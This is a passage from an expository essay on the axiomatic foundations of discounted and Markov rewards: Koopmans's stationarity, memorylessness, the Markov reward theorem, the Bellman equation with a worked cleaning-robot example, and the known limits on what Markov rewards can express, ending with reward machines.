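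- *Non-complementarity*: if (c, S) ≿ (c′, S), then (c, S′) ≿ (c′, S′). Likewise, if (c, S) ≿ (c, S′), then (c′, S) ≿ (c′, S′).
- *Stationarity*: (c, S) ≿ (c, S′) if and only if S ≿ S′.

Non-complementarity makes today and the rest of the future separable. Stationarity means that if two streams have the same first day, deleting that day and moving everything else one day earlier doesn't change the preference between them.

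Together, these postulates let us calculate the utility of a stream from two numbers, one for today and one for everything after it:

U(c, S) = W(v(c), U(S))

Here v(c) is the value of today's consumption, and W is a rule for combining the two numbers. The function U appears on both sides because, by stationarity, the agent ranks later streams just as it would if they began today. W doesn't have to be a sum, but Koopmans showed that his postulates still imply impatience, a preference for having good things sooner, at least for broad classes of streams.

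We get the usual formula for discounting if preferences are also strongly separable. The utility of a stream is then V₁(c₁) + V₂(c₂) + V₃(c₃) + …, and by stationarity V₂(c₁) + V₃(c₂) + V₄(c₃) + … must rank all streams in the same way. If the attributes vary finely enough, two sums can only give the same ranking if they differ in nothing but their zero and unit. Each V must therefore be the one before it multiplied by a fixed positive number δ, apart from constants that make no difference to the ranking. So

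U = V(c₁) + δ × V(c₂) + δ² × V(c₃) + …

The number δ is the *discount factor*. If δ is 0.9, a pleasure worth 10 today is worth 9 if it comes tomorrow and 8.1 if it comes the day after. In a finite stream δ can also be 1 or more, and at 1 the agent doesn't discount at all. Over an infinite future δ needs to be below 1, because otherwise the sum can be infinite. Without discounting, one unit of pleasure every day and two units every day would both add up to infinity, so the agent couldn't rank one above the other.

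*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* presents an argument for stationarity based on consistency over time. Suppose you would rather have 10 units of pleasure today than 11 tomorrow, but would rather have 11 units in five days than 10 in four. If your attitude to delay doesn't change, in four days you will want the 10 immediately, contrary to your earlier plan. This can't happen with a constant daily discount factor δ. Today you compare 10 with 11δ, and for the later pair you compare 10δ⁴ with 11δ⁵. The second comparison is the first multiplied by δ⁴, so your preference is the same in both.

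Economists used the formula before anyone had axioms for it. *Intertemporal Choice with Different Short-Term and Long-Term Discount Factors* credits discounted utility to a 1937 paper by Paul Samuelson and identifies stationarity as the main assumption behind constant discounting. Koopmans's original analysis had technical problems. For example, Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008) mention that his postulates unexpectedly implied bounded utility. Their paper, *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, offers a simpler and more general version of his analysis.

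### Memorylessness

These results don't apply directly to an agent that acts one step at a time. Debreu's theorem assumes that we can fill each position in a list however we like. In *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) point out that we can't fill in an agent's history this way, since each step has to begin where the last one ended. A robot that has just entered the kitchen can't start its next step in the garage. The paper therefore begins with the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms and adds conditions on preferences between lotteries over trajectories.

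A *transition* consists of a state, an action and the state that follows. A *trajectory* is a sequence of transitions. We write t · τ for the transition t followed by the trajectory τ, and ε for the empty trajectory, which has a utility of 0. We call it the *Markov property* that the probability of the next state depends only on the current state and action.

The four axioms already give each trajectory a utility, but they treat each one as a separate item with no relation to the rest. A robot in the hall might want to turn left if it came from the kitchen and right if it came from the bedroom, even if its prospects from the hall are otherwise the same. To know what to do, it would have to remember its whole past. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh exclude this with an axiom they call *memorylessness*. For any trajectory τ that ends in a state s, and any lotteries L and M over what happens from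 s onwards,

τ · L ≿ τ · M if and only if L ≿ M.

In words, the agent can ignore the past when it compares possible futures from the same state. They prove that preferences satisfy this axiom and the other four if and only if some utility function of the following form represents them:

u(t · τ) = r(t) + m(t) × u(τ)

Each transition has a reward r(t) and a positive multiplier m(t), which scales the utility of everything that follows.

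Preferences of this form are memoryless. If we put the same transition t before L and M, their expected utilities become r(t) + m(t) × u(L) and r(t) + m(t) × u(M). Because m(t) is positive, L and M stay in the same order. Repeating this for every transition in τ shows that putting all of τ before L and M also preserves their order.

The converse holds because von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities are unique apart from their zero and unit. Memorylessness implies that u(t · L) and u(L) rank the lotteries L in the same order. Both are expected utilities, so u(t · L) = r(t) + m(t)u(L), where m(t) is positive. Koopmans's W could combine today and the future in many ways, but if preferences over lotteries obey the four axioms, W must be a straight-line function of the future's utility.

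The multiplier allows the past to change how much the future matters. Weirich observes that a tennis player's past training makes future tennis more valuable to her, but we can still rank her possible futures independently of her past. Suppose for simplicity that training doubles the utility of everything she does afterwards. Then m(t) is 2 for the training session, and a match worth 3 by itself contributes 6 after training. Her preferences are memoryless because doubling all later utilities doesn't change how she ranks her possible futures. But we can't calculate a trajectory's utility by adding fixed values for training and playing.

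### From multipliers to a plain sum

To get a plain sum, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh replace memorylessness with a stronger axiom, *additivity*. Let τ₁ and τ₂ be two trajectories that end in the same state, L and M lotteries that start from that state, N and K any two lotteries, and p any probability. Then

p(τ₁ · L) + (1 − p)N ≿ p(τ₁ · M) + (1 − p)K

if and only if

p(τ₂ · L) + (1 − p)N ≿ p(τ₂ · M) + (1 − p)K.

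The trajectory τ₁ comes before L in one gamble and before M in the other, with the same probability. The axiom requires that replacing τ₁ with τ₂ in both gambles doesn't change the preference between them, even if their other outcomes also differ.

If utilities are sums, this is easy to verify. Both sides of the first comparison contain the term p × u(τ₁), so it cancels. In the second comparison, p × u(τ₂) cancels, leaving the same terms as before.

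To see why the axiom also forces m(t) to be 1, consider an even chance of getting either τ or nothing. Its two halves are interchangeable, so an agent is certainly indifferent between "τ or nothing" and "nothing or τ". If we now put t in front of the first half of each gamble, additivity requires the agent to stay indifferent between

½(t · τ) + ½ε and ½t + ½τ.

The first gamble has an expected utility of ½[r(t) + m(t) × u(τ)] and the second ½[r(t) + u(τ)]. These are equal only if m(t) = 1 or u(τ) = 0. If the match is worth 3 to the tennis player without training, she prefers the first gamble by 1.5, because she would rather train before a match than train with no match to follow.

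Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh admit that additivity is hard to interpret, and in an appendix they give an alternative that I find much clearer. Take two pasts, τ₁ and τ₂, that end in the same state, and two futures, τ₃ and τ₄, that start from it. The agent must be indifferent between a gamble with equal chances of τ₁ · τ₃ and τ₂ · τ₄ and a gamble with equal chances of τ₁ · τ₄ and τ₂ · τ₃. Each past and each future is equally likely in both gambles, which differ only in which past is paired with which future. Together with memorylessness, this condition gives the same theorem.

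The console example fails the corresponding test. An even chance of "Nintendo with its game" or "PlayStation with its game" has a utility of 10. If we swap the games so that each console comes with the other's game, the chance of getting each console and each game is still one half, but the gamble has a utility of 0. Someone whose utility is a sum over items would be indifferent between the two gambles.

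An even stronger axiom covers tasks in which only the final result matters, such as a game of chess. It makes the agent indifferent between any two trajectories with the same start and end states, and the utility of a trajectory becomes φ(end) − φ(start) for some function φ on states. The axiom does not fit gymnastics or figure skating, where judges score the whole routine.

### Bowling and colleagues' discount

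Bowling and colleagues use a different fifth axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*, which covers both plain and discounted sums. If A and B are lotteries over histories and t is a transition, the axiom requires the preference between t · A and t · B to be γ(t) times as strong as the preference between A and B, where γ(t) is a number from 0 to 1. Because their histories contain observations instead of states, their theorem also applies when the agent can't see the whole state of its environment.

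An agent that only ranks lotteries can express this. In terms of utility, the requirement is

u(t · A) − u(t · B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)].

We can move the negative terms to the other side and divide by 1 + γ(t), so that the weights add up to 1 and we can read them as probabilities. With ~ for indifference, the axiom is then

1/(1 + γ(t)) (t · A) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) B ~ 1/(1 + γ(t)) (t · B) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) A.

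If γ(t) is ½, for example, the agent must be indifferent between two gambles. The first gives a two-thirds chance of t · A and a one-third chance of B. The second gives a two-thirds chance of t · B and a one-third chance of A. If γ(t) is 1, all the probabilities are one half, so the agent is equally likely to get A or B in either gamble and doesn't mind which of them t delays, even if one is much better than the other.

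Their *Markov reward theorem* states that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if some utility function of the following form represents them:

u(t · h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

Here h is any history that follows t, and r(t) is a Markov reward, which depends only on the current step.

If utility has this form, both sides of the axiom, multiplied by 1 + γ(t), equal r(t) + γ(t) × u(A) + γ(t) × u(B), so the agent is indifferent. Conversely, suppose the axiom holds, and let B be the empty history, whose utility is 0. The axiom then becomes u(t · A) = u(t) + γ(t) × u(A), which is the required formula with r(t) defined as u(t).

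Applying the formula again and again gives the utility of a whole history:

u = r(t₁) + γ(t₁) × r(t₂) + γ(t₁) × γ(t₂) × r(t₃) + …

If γ is the same number below 1 for every transition, this is Koopmans's discounting. If γ is always 1, utility is a plain sum of rewards, and the axiom is then equivalent to additivity, given the other four axioms. If γ is 0 for some transition, rewards after that transition don't count, which can represent the end of a game.

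Bowling and colleagues also state that their axiom is equivalent to memorylessness if γ can be any non-negative number, but their proof assumes that γ is above zero. The equivalence fails when γ is zero, because the agent is then indifferent between all futures that follow the transition, even those it would otherwise rank differently.

Without the requirement that rewards be Markov, the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms would be enough to make utility a sum of rewards. We could define the reward for each step as the amount by which it changes the utility of the history so far, and the rewards would add up to the utility of the whole history. The household that gave one false alarm a utility of −5 and two a utility of −40 could use a reward of −5 for the first and −35 for the second. But assigning the right reward requires remembering whether there has already been a false alarm, and in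 general it might require remembering the entire history.

A plain sum of rewards can also produce discounting. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh leave the discount factor out of their model and instead let the process end at random. If an otherwise endless process has a 10% chance of stopping after each step, the second reward arrives with probability 0.9, the third with 0.81, and so on. The expected total is the same as for an agent that is sure the process will continue but multiplies rewards by 0.9 for each step of delay. The discount factor can therefore represent how much the agent cares about later steps or how likely it thinks they are.

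### The Bellman equation

The practical reason for assuming rewards of this kind is that they make planning manageable. If an environment has 10 states and the agent acts for 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences of states. A computer evaluating a billion sequences per second would need more than 3,000 years to evaluate them all. If each sequence could have any utility, there would be no general way to avoid doing so.

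With Markov rewards, an agent can work backwards from the end. Let Vₖ(s) be the highest expected utility that it can get from state s with k steps left, and let V₀(s) be 0. Then

Vₖ(s) = max over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [r(s, a, s′) + γ × Vₖ₋₁(s′)]

This is the *Bellman equation*, named after the American mathematician Richard Bellman. The sum runs over the possible next states s′, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of s′ if the agent takes action a in state s. Each next state contributes an immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best way to continue from there.

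The equation uses both kinds of addition. Inside the brackets, it adds the reward for this step to the value of later steps. It then weights the total for each possible next state by that state's probability and adds the results, as independence allows. For 10 states and 20 steps, the agent needs one value for each combination of state and steps left, or 200 in all. If it has four actions, it calculates at most 200 × 4 × 10 = 8,000 terms.

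The calculation works because the best continuation from s′ doesn't depend on how the agent reached it. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh show why. After a past trajectory τ, the agent wants to maximize the expected value of u(τ) + m(τ) × u(future), where m(τ) is the product of the multipliers so far. It can't change u(τ), and m(τ) is positive, so it only has to maximize the expected utility of the future. By the Markov property, the probabilities of different futures depend only on the current state. The agent can therefore forget τ altogether. Their proof allows any positive multiplier, so memorylessness is enough for planning backwards and we don't need a plain sum. (If the number of steps is limited, the steps left count as part of the state.)

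### A three-step example

Suppose a cleaning robot has three hours to work. Its battery can be full, low or flat. Each hour it can clean, which earns a reward of 3, or charge, which earns nothing and leaves the battery full. Cleaning on a full battery has an even chance of leaving it low at the end of the hour. Cleaning on a low battery has an even chance of leaving it flat, and then the robot can do nothing more. There is no discounting, so γ is 1.

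With one hour left, there are no later rewards to consider, so the robot should clean if it can. Cleaning is worth 3 whether the battery is full or low, and a flat battery is worth 0.

With two hours left and a full battery, cleaning earns 3 now and leaves a battery that is worth another 3 whether it is full or low, so the total is 6. On a low battery, cleaning earns 3 and leaves an even chance of a low or flat battery, so the expected total is 3 + 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 4.5. Charging earns nothing now and 3 in the last hour, so the robot should still clean.

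With three hours left and a low battery, cleaning is worth 3 + 0.5 × 4.5 + 0.5 × 0 = 5.25. Charging leaves a full battery with two hours to go, which is worth 6. So now the robot should charge. The full set of values is:

| Hours left | Full battery | Low battery | Flat battery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 (clean) | 3 (clean) | 0 |
| 2 | 6 (clean) | 4.5 (clean) | 0 |
| 3 | 8.25 (clean) | 6 (charge) | 0 |

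The robot calculated each value from the row above, without listing the possible histories. A fourth hour would require only one more row.

Discounting can change the decision. If γ is 0.8, a full battery with two hours left is worth 3 + 0.8 × 3 = 5.4, and a low battery is worth 3 + 0.8 × 1.5 = 4.2. With three hours left and a low battery, charging is worth 0.8 × 5.4 = 4.32 and cleaning is worth 3 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 4.2 = 4.68. The robot should therefore clean. Charging first is better only if γ is above about 0.87.

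The same numbers help us judge an unfinished history. After the first hour, a robot that cleaned and ran flat has earned 3. One that charged has earned 0, but its full battery is worth 6. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) proves that if someone's preferences between unfinished trajectories agree in a certain way with their preferences between lotteries over infinite ones, they rank unfinished trajectories by *bootstrapped return*. This is the reward so far plus the value of the state reached, so charging scores 6 and running flat scores 3. Their ranking therefore depends on what they expect to happen next as well as what they want.

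### The reward hypothesis

In 2004 Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed the *reward hypothesis*. According to this hypothesis, we can think of all goals and purposes as maximizing the expected value of a sum of rewards, where each reward is a single number that the agent receives. John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence, described intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world. Bowling and colleagues argue that if Sutton and McCarthy are both right, solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build artificial intelligence.

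*Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that whether the hypothesis is true depends on what "goals and purposes" means. It is trivially true if a goal is just a rule that specifies one action for each state. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh observe that we can then give a reward of +1 whenever the agent follows the rule and −1 whenever it doesn't. But to write these rewards, the designer must already know what the agent should do in every state. Bowling and colleagues make the related complaint that if goals are defined by behaviour, intelligence involves little more than carrying out the rule or restating it.

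Bowling and colleagues instead take a goal to be a preference ranking over lotteries on finite histories. This makes the hypothesis a substantial claim, and the Markov reward theorem gives the conditions under which it is true. Some reward and discount will represent a person's preferences exactly when those preferences satisfy all five axioms. They also give an algorithm for finding the reward and discount. It needs only short histories, because the utility of a transition by itself gives r(t), and the utility of the same transition twice in a row gives the discount. If the transition is worth 2 once and 3.8 twice in a row, then 2 + γ × 2 = 3.8, so γ is 0.9. With 10 observations and four actions, the algorithm has to compare only about 80 short histories and some lotteries over them.

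The theorem also needs assumptions about how rewards relate to goals. One is about how to compare *policies*, which are complete rules for choosing actions. Bowling and colleagues count one policy as at least as good as another if, after some point, it always leads to an equally good or better lottery over histories. A policy that is worse for the first million steps and better from then on is therefore better overall. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) separates such assumptions, which give rewards their meaning, from the axioms, which restrict the form of the preferences. Other assumptions could link rewards to goals differently, and the paper leaves a full study of them to future work.

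A more important limitation is that the theorem assumes the axioms and doesn't show that anyone's goals satisfy them. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a designer who writes down a Markov reward function forces her goal to obey all five axioms, whether or not she has thought about them, and that she should ask if this is appropriate. Completeness, for example, requires her to prefer one lottery in every pair or be indifferent between them. If she thinks two outcomes are incomparable, so that neither is better and they aren't equally good, no reward function can express that.

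Bowling and colleagues consider the objection that people often violate the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. They answer that stating a goal is different from pursuing it, so irrational behaviour doesn't show that the goal itself violates the axioms. This is a good reply when people make mistakes, but it is less convincing when they have thought carefully and still stand by a preference that violates an axiom, as some people do with the Allais choices, because then the violation is part of what they want.

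## What a sum of rewards cannot express

Suppose each of your next two years will be either good or bad, and you can choose between two lotteries. The first gives you two good years or two bad years, with equal chances. The second gives you one good year and one bad year, with equal chances of either order. Each year has a 50% chance of being good in both lotteries, so they differ only in whether the two years match.

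If the utility of the two years is the sum of each year's utility, you must be indifferent between the two lotteries. Let a good year add g₁ if it comes first and g₂ if it comes second, and let a bad year add b₁ or b₂. The first lottery is worth ½(g₁ + g₂) + ½(b₁ + b₂), and the second is worth ½(g₁ + b₂) + ½(b₁ + g₂), which is the same total. Discounting makes no difference, because it only changes the sizes of g₂ and b₂.

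Many people prefer one lottery to the other. You might prefer the second because it rules out two bad years, a preference economists call *correlation aversion*. Someone else might prefer the first because it offers a chance of two good years. Neither preference violates independence. Suppose two good years have a utility of 10, one good and one bad year 7, and two bad years 0. The second lottery then has an expected utility of 7 and the first 5. You can weight these utilities by probability and add them across histories, but you can't get them by adding up values for single years.

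### Risk and uneven lives

When utility is a sum over years, your attitude to risk also fixes your attitude to ups and downs, so the sum can't represent someone who dislikes risk but doesn't mind an uneven income. Suppose the value of a year is the square root of its income. You would then rather have 5 for certain in a given year than an even chance of 9 or 1, because √5 is about 2.24 and the gamble is worth only 2. For the same reason, you would rather have 5 in each of two years than 9 in one and 1 in the other.

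The economists David Kreps and Evan Porteus showed in 1978 how to separate the two attitudes, and Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin published a widely used version in 1989. Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, describes the general pattern. A *risk aggregator* turns the possible values of the future into a single number, and a *time aggregator* combines that number with what you consume now. Epstein and Zin's formula uses a power function for each:

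U = [(1 − β) × c^ρ + β × M^ρ]^(1/ρ), where M = (E[U′^α])^(1/α)

Here c is consumption now, U′ is the value of life from next year on, E is the expected value, and β is the weight on the future. The number α describes the attitude to risk. If α is 1, M is the expected value of U′, and the lower α is, the further M falls below it when the future is uncertain. The number ρ describes the attitude to unevenness over time in the same way.

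To compare the two lotteries, we can set β to ½, so that both years count equally, and let consumption equal income. The first year's income reveals the second year's, so all the uncertainty comes before the first year.

An agent who minds only risk might have ρ = 1 and α = ½. Two good years are worth 9 to her and two bad years 1, so the first lottery is worth (½√9 + ½√1)² = 4. One year of each kind is worth 5 in either order, so the second lottery is worth 5. For an agent who minds only unevenness, the values are the other way round:

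| | Two alike | One of each |
|---|---|---|
| Minds only risk (ρ = 1, α = ½) | 4 | 5 |
| Minds only unevenness (ρ = ½, α = 1) | 5 | 4 |
| Minds both equally (ρ = ½, α = ½) | 4 | 4 |

When α and ρ are equal, the formula reduces to U^ρ = (1 − β) × c^ρ + β × E[U′^ρ], which is an ordinary discounted sum, and the agent is indifferent again.

Separating the two attitudes can make an agent care about when she learns the outcome. Suppose the agent who minds only risk earns 1 this year, and a coin decides whether she earns 9 or 1 next year. If someone tosses the coin now, her prospects are worth (½√5 + ½√1)², or about 2.62. If the toss comes next year, they are worth ½ × 1 + ½ × 4 = 2.5. She would give up some income to know sooner, even if she can't do anything with the information. The possible income histories and their probabilities are the same in both cases, so these preferences don't fit expected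 utility over income histories. Kreps and Porteus gave up the assumption that a lottery over lotteries is as good as a single lottery with the same final probabilities.

Someone averse to correlation can also keep expected utility, for example by using the square root of her total income over both years as her utility. The second lottery then has an expected utility of √10, or about 3.16, and the first only 2.83, and she doesn't care when the coin lands. But her willingness to gamble next year depends on what she earned this year, which the Epstein-Zin agent can ignore.

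### Tasks that no Markov reward captures

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked which tasks a designer can give an agent through Markov rewards. They considered three ways to state a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of trajectories of a fixed length. The rankings can leave some pairs uncompared. For each way, they proved that some tasks in some environments have no suitable Markov reward.

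Their smallest interesting example has two states and two actions. Suppose a robot cleans the kitchen and then the hall, and it can vacuum or mop each. The designer accepts only the policies that do each job once:

| | Vacuum the hall | Mop the hall |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuum the kitchen | rejected | accepted |
| Mop the kitchen | accepted | rejected |

A Markov reward assigns one number to each job in each room, four in all. The two accepted policies together use each number once, and so do the two rejected policies, so both pairs have the same total value. If both accepted policies are optimal, with value V, the values of the rejected policies must add up to 2V. Neither can be worth more than V, so both are worth V and are optimal too. The task "always move in the same direction" on a grid also has no suitable Markov reward.

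Some of these results depend on requiring all acceptable policies to be equally good. Suppose the designer rejects only the policy that mops both rooms. No reward can make exactly the other three policies optimal. But a reward of 1 for vacuuming a room and 0 for mopping it gives those three policies values of 2, 1 and 1, which are all higher than the 0 for mopping both rooms.

Abel and colleagues also found failures that seem harmless. If two policies differ only in a state the robot never reaches, no reward can make one better than the other. Bowling and colleagues reply that these policies produce the same histories, so a goal about what happens gives no reason to prefer one to the other. The cleaning task is different because it violates Bowling and colleagues' fifth axiom.

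To find out how common such failures are, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting they tested, usually in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly all settings, some of the sets had no suitable reward. The share with a suitable reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike, which makes sense because policies that differ more leave more combinations for a reward to exclude.

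Their test for a suitable reward is efficient. It calculates how often each acceptable policy takes each action in each state, and does the same for every policy that differs from an acceptable one by a single action. It then searches for rewards that put the acceptable policies ahead of the others by the largest possible margin. If the largest margin is zero, no suitable reward exists. The designer needs to know the environment to run the test. A task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments even though no single reward works in both.

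A designer can express more with several rewards than with one. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, proves that multidimensional rewards can characterize every set of deterministic policies apart from degenerate cases. In the cleaning task, the designer could count vacuumed rooms and mopped rooms separately, and accept a policy if both counts are at least one. Bowling and colleagues point out that this extra freedom violates at least one of their axioms.

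### Several objectives, risk and possibility

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, require a reward to rank all policies as the designer does, not just to put the best policy first. Learning algorithms often stop at an imperfect policy, so the reward has to favour the better of two imperfect ones.

They first consider agents with several objectives, each with its own reward. A single Markov reward can replace these rewards only if the designer's ranking is equivalent to ranking by a weighted sum of the objectives, with fixed weights. That excludes most other rules, such as giving one objective absolute priority, maximizing one once another has reached a threshold, or maximizing whichever is doing worst.

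For example, suppose three policies have expected totals for speed and safety of (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1). A designer who cares about the worse of the two totals ranks the third policy first. In any weighted sum of the totals with fixed weights, the third policy's value is halfway between the other two, so it can't beat both. Skalse and Abate compare their result to a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which gives conditions under which a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

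Skalse and Abate's second result is about risk. A designer might prefer a policy that reliably earns 5 to one with an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the second earns 5.5 on average. Expected utility theory usually represents this preference with a utility function that rises more slowly as the total grows, such as a logarithm. Skalse and Abate prove that if the discount factor is at least 0.5, we cannot write new rewards whose total is the logarithm of the old total. At those discount factors, if two reward functions rank all infinite histories in the same way, their totals can differ only in their zero point and unit.

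They leave open whether the condition on the discount factor is necessary, but some condition of this kind is needed. If the discount factor is 0.1 and the possible rewards are 0, 4 and 9, the first step at which two histories earn different rewards decides which is better, whatever happens later. The same is true if the possible rewards are 0, 5 and 9. The two reward functions therefore rank all histories the same way, but changing the zero point and unit doesn't turn one's totals into the other's. In practice this hardly matters, because designers typically use discount factors of at least 0.9.

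The result also assumes that the discount factor is the same at every step. If it can vary, as it can in Bowling and colleagues' theorem, one kind of risk aversion fits. Suppose the utility of a history is 1 − e^(−total), where the total is a plain sum of non-negative rewards. For a step with reward r, followed by a total of R, we have

1 − e^(−(r + R)) = (1 − e^(−r)) + e^(−r) × (1 − e^(−R)).

So the new reward for the step is 1 − e^(−r), and the discount factor is e^(−r). This works because past rewards only scale the utility of the future and don't change how the agent ranks its options. With a square root or a logarithm, past rewards can change the ranking.

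Skalse and Abate's third class consists of *modal* tasks, which depend on what the agent could do as well as on what it does. An example is "always be able to return to the start". A robot can satisfy this without ever going back, as long as it avoids doors that lock behind it. In any one environment, the designer can work out which states have no way back and penalize them. But no single reward function works in every environment, unless the task doesn't really depend on what is possible. If someone fits a new lock to the pantry door, the old reward becomes wrong. Basing the reward on more of the robot's history wouldn't help, because a record of where it has been doesn't show whether it could still get back.

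### Objectives with different discount rates

Even objectives that each have a perfectly good Markov reward can be impossible to combine into one. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, illustrates this with someone who can either work or play each day. Playing earns 0.5 with a daily discount factor of 0.5, and working earns 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. If we add the two discounted totals, four possible plans have these values:

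| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Always play | 0.5 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 1.00 |
| Always work | 0.3 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 0.5 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 0.75 + 0.81 × 3 = 3.18 |

We can find the best plan by comparing the two activities day by day. Today, playing adds 0.5 and working adds 0.3. Tomorrow, playing adds 0.25 and working adds 0.27, and working also adds more on every later day. So the best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on.

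But tomorrow the person faces the same choice. If she restarts the calculation, playing adds 0.5 and working adds 0.3, so she plays and puts off work for another day. If she does this every day, she always plays, which is the worst of the four plans.

A Markov reward can't make "play once, then work" the only optimal plan. The environment has just one state, so the reward for each activity is the same every day, and some plan that does the same thing every day must be optimal.

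Pitis proves a general version, that no Markov combination of objectives satisfies four requirements together. Each objective and their combination must satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. What the agent prefers today for tomorrow must match what it will prefer tomorrow. If two options are equally good under every objective, they must be equally good under the combination. The rule for combining must work for any set of objectives and give each some influence.

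The proof starts from Harsanyi's theorem, which gives the combined value as w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ with fixed weights. If we delay the same future by one step, its contribution becomes w₁γ₁V₁ + w₂γ₂V₂. But the combined agent has a single discount factor γ, so that contribution must also equal γ(w₁V₁ + w₂V₂). This can hold for all futures only if γ₁ and γ₂ both equal γ.

Pitis solves the problem by letting the weights depend on the past. After each step, the agent multiplies each objective's weight by that objective's discount factor and divides the result by the combined discount factor. If the combined factor is 0.9, the weight of work stays at 1 and the weight of play falls to 0.5 ÷ 0.9 = 0.56 after one day. Playing is then worth 0.28 and working 0.3, so the agent keeps to its plan. It only has to remember one extra number for each objective. In this example it could just count the days, because the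 weights depend only on how many have passed.

This makes the agent consistent by applying the first day's preferences to every later day. That seems reasonable for one person's resolution to start work tomorrow, but much less so if the steps are generations. Pitis proposes a compromise called *historical discounting*, in which the influence of earlier preferences gradually fades. In an example where preferences also change during the first ten steps, a slow fade scores 3.198 by the first day's preferences, compared with 3.200 if those preferences apply forever.

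### Putting the past into the state

Most of these examples fail because the reward depends on something the state leaves out. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh suggest adding more information about the past to the state when preferences aren't Markov. If we add all of it, any utility function over finite histories becomes a sum of Markov rewards. We let the state be the whole history so far and set every reward to zero except the last, which equals the utility of the complete history. The rewards then sum to that utility. The final reward is Markov because the current state contains everything that led up to it.

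In the two-year example, the reward is 0 in the first year. In the second, it is 10 if both years were good, 7 if one was good and one was bad, and 0 if both were bad. In the cleaning task, the robot gets no reward in the kitchen, and a reward of 1 in the hall if it does a different job there than in the kitchen. If nobody knows in advance which step will be the last, we can instead set the reward at each step to the change in utility at that step.

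This restores addition over time, but it doesn't help with a preference that violates independence. Bowling and colleagues discuss an agent that first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between 0 and 1. Its score is the average total minus a penalty for variance. Suppose the penalty is three times the variance. Always choosing 1 gives totals of 1 or 2, for a score of 1.5 − 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. Choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a total of 1, for a score of 1. To do this, the agent has to remember the first reward, which Bowling and colleagues say we can add to the state.

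A Markov reward can then favour the right policy, but it can't reproduce the agent's whole ranking. An even chance of 1 or nothing scores 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25, below the 0 for getting nothing for certain, although the gamble can't turn out any worse than that. The independence axiom rules out this ordering, so no reward can represent the ranking, however much information the state contains. The same is true of Buchak's risk-weighted rule when r(p) differs from p, and of Epstein and Zin's formula when α and ρ differ.

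The designer who wanted to balance speed and safety could mean either of two things. If she compares expected totals, she prefers a coin flip between (2, 0) and (0, 2) to either outcome, because its expected totals are (1, 1). Like the parent's preference for a coin flip, this violates independence. If she wants each actual history to be balanced, she can set a history's utility to the smaller of its two totals. The coin flip then has an expected utility of zero, and a sum of rewards can express her goal as long as the state includes both running totals.

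### What a full record costs

With 10 observations and four actions, each step can go in 40 ways, so there are 40²⁰, or about 10³², possible histories of 20 steps. The Bellman equation needed only 200 values for 10 states and 20 steps because all histories that reached the same state at the same step shared one value. If the state is the whole history, no two histories share a state, so each needs its own value.

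Learning becomes harder for the same reason. The agent never returns to a state, so what it learns after one history doesn't help with another unless it can recognize what they have in common. Abel and colleagues give this as one reason for focusing on Markov rewards.

Giving all the reward at the end makes learning harder. As Abel and colleagues observe, rewards both define the task and guide the agent while it learns. Suppose only one sequence of 20 actions is rewarded. With four actions to choose from at each step, an agent that acts at random has about one chance in a trillion of finding it. If each correct step were rewarded separately and the agent could restart freely, it would need at most 80 attempts, four for each step. The two reward schemes can have the same best policy, but only the second is useful for learning it.

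### How much of the past is enough

Fortunately, few tasks depend on every detail of the past. The household that gave one false alarm a utility of −5 and two a utility of −40 only needs to know how many there have been:

| Memory before | Event | Memory after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No false alarm | False alarm | One false alarm | −5 |
| One false alarm | False alarm | Two, robot unplugged | −35 |

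A quiet night brings no reward and leaves the memory unchanged. Computer scientists call this kind of system a *reward machine*, which is a finite set of memory states with rules for how events change the memory and what reward each change brings. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) explains that adding the machine's state to what the agent observes makes the environment Markov. The paper also distinguishes tasks in which the reward arrives when the memory should change, as it does here, from tasks in which it doesn't. If the household gave the whole −40 at the end of the year, the agent would get no signal when it needed to start counting.

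*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that reward machines can express a ranking that Markov rewards can't, one with the same pattern as the cleaning task. To use a reward machine, someone still has to specify which events matter, and the agent needs a way to recognize them.

Haskell asks what the smallest sufficient memory is, and derives it from the agent's preferences instead of choosing it in advance. Two histories can share a memory if they meet three conditions:

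- They end in the same physical state.
- The agent values any given plan for the future equally after either one.
- If the same next step follows both, the resulting histories also meet these conditions.

By Wednesday, an agent's memory can be the same whether its only false alarm was on Monday or Tuesday. If someone's utility is the square root of her lifetime income, her memory can be the same after earning 9 and then 1 as after earning 1 and then 9, because only the total matters.

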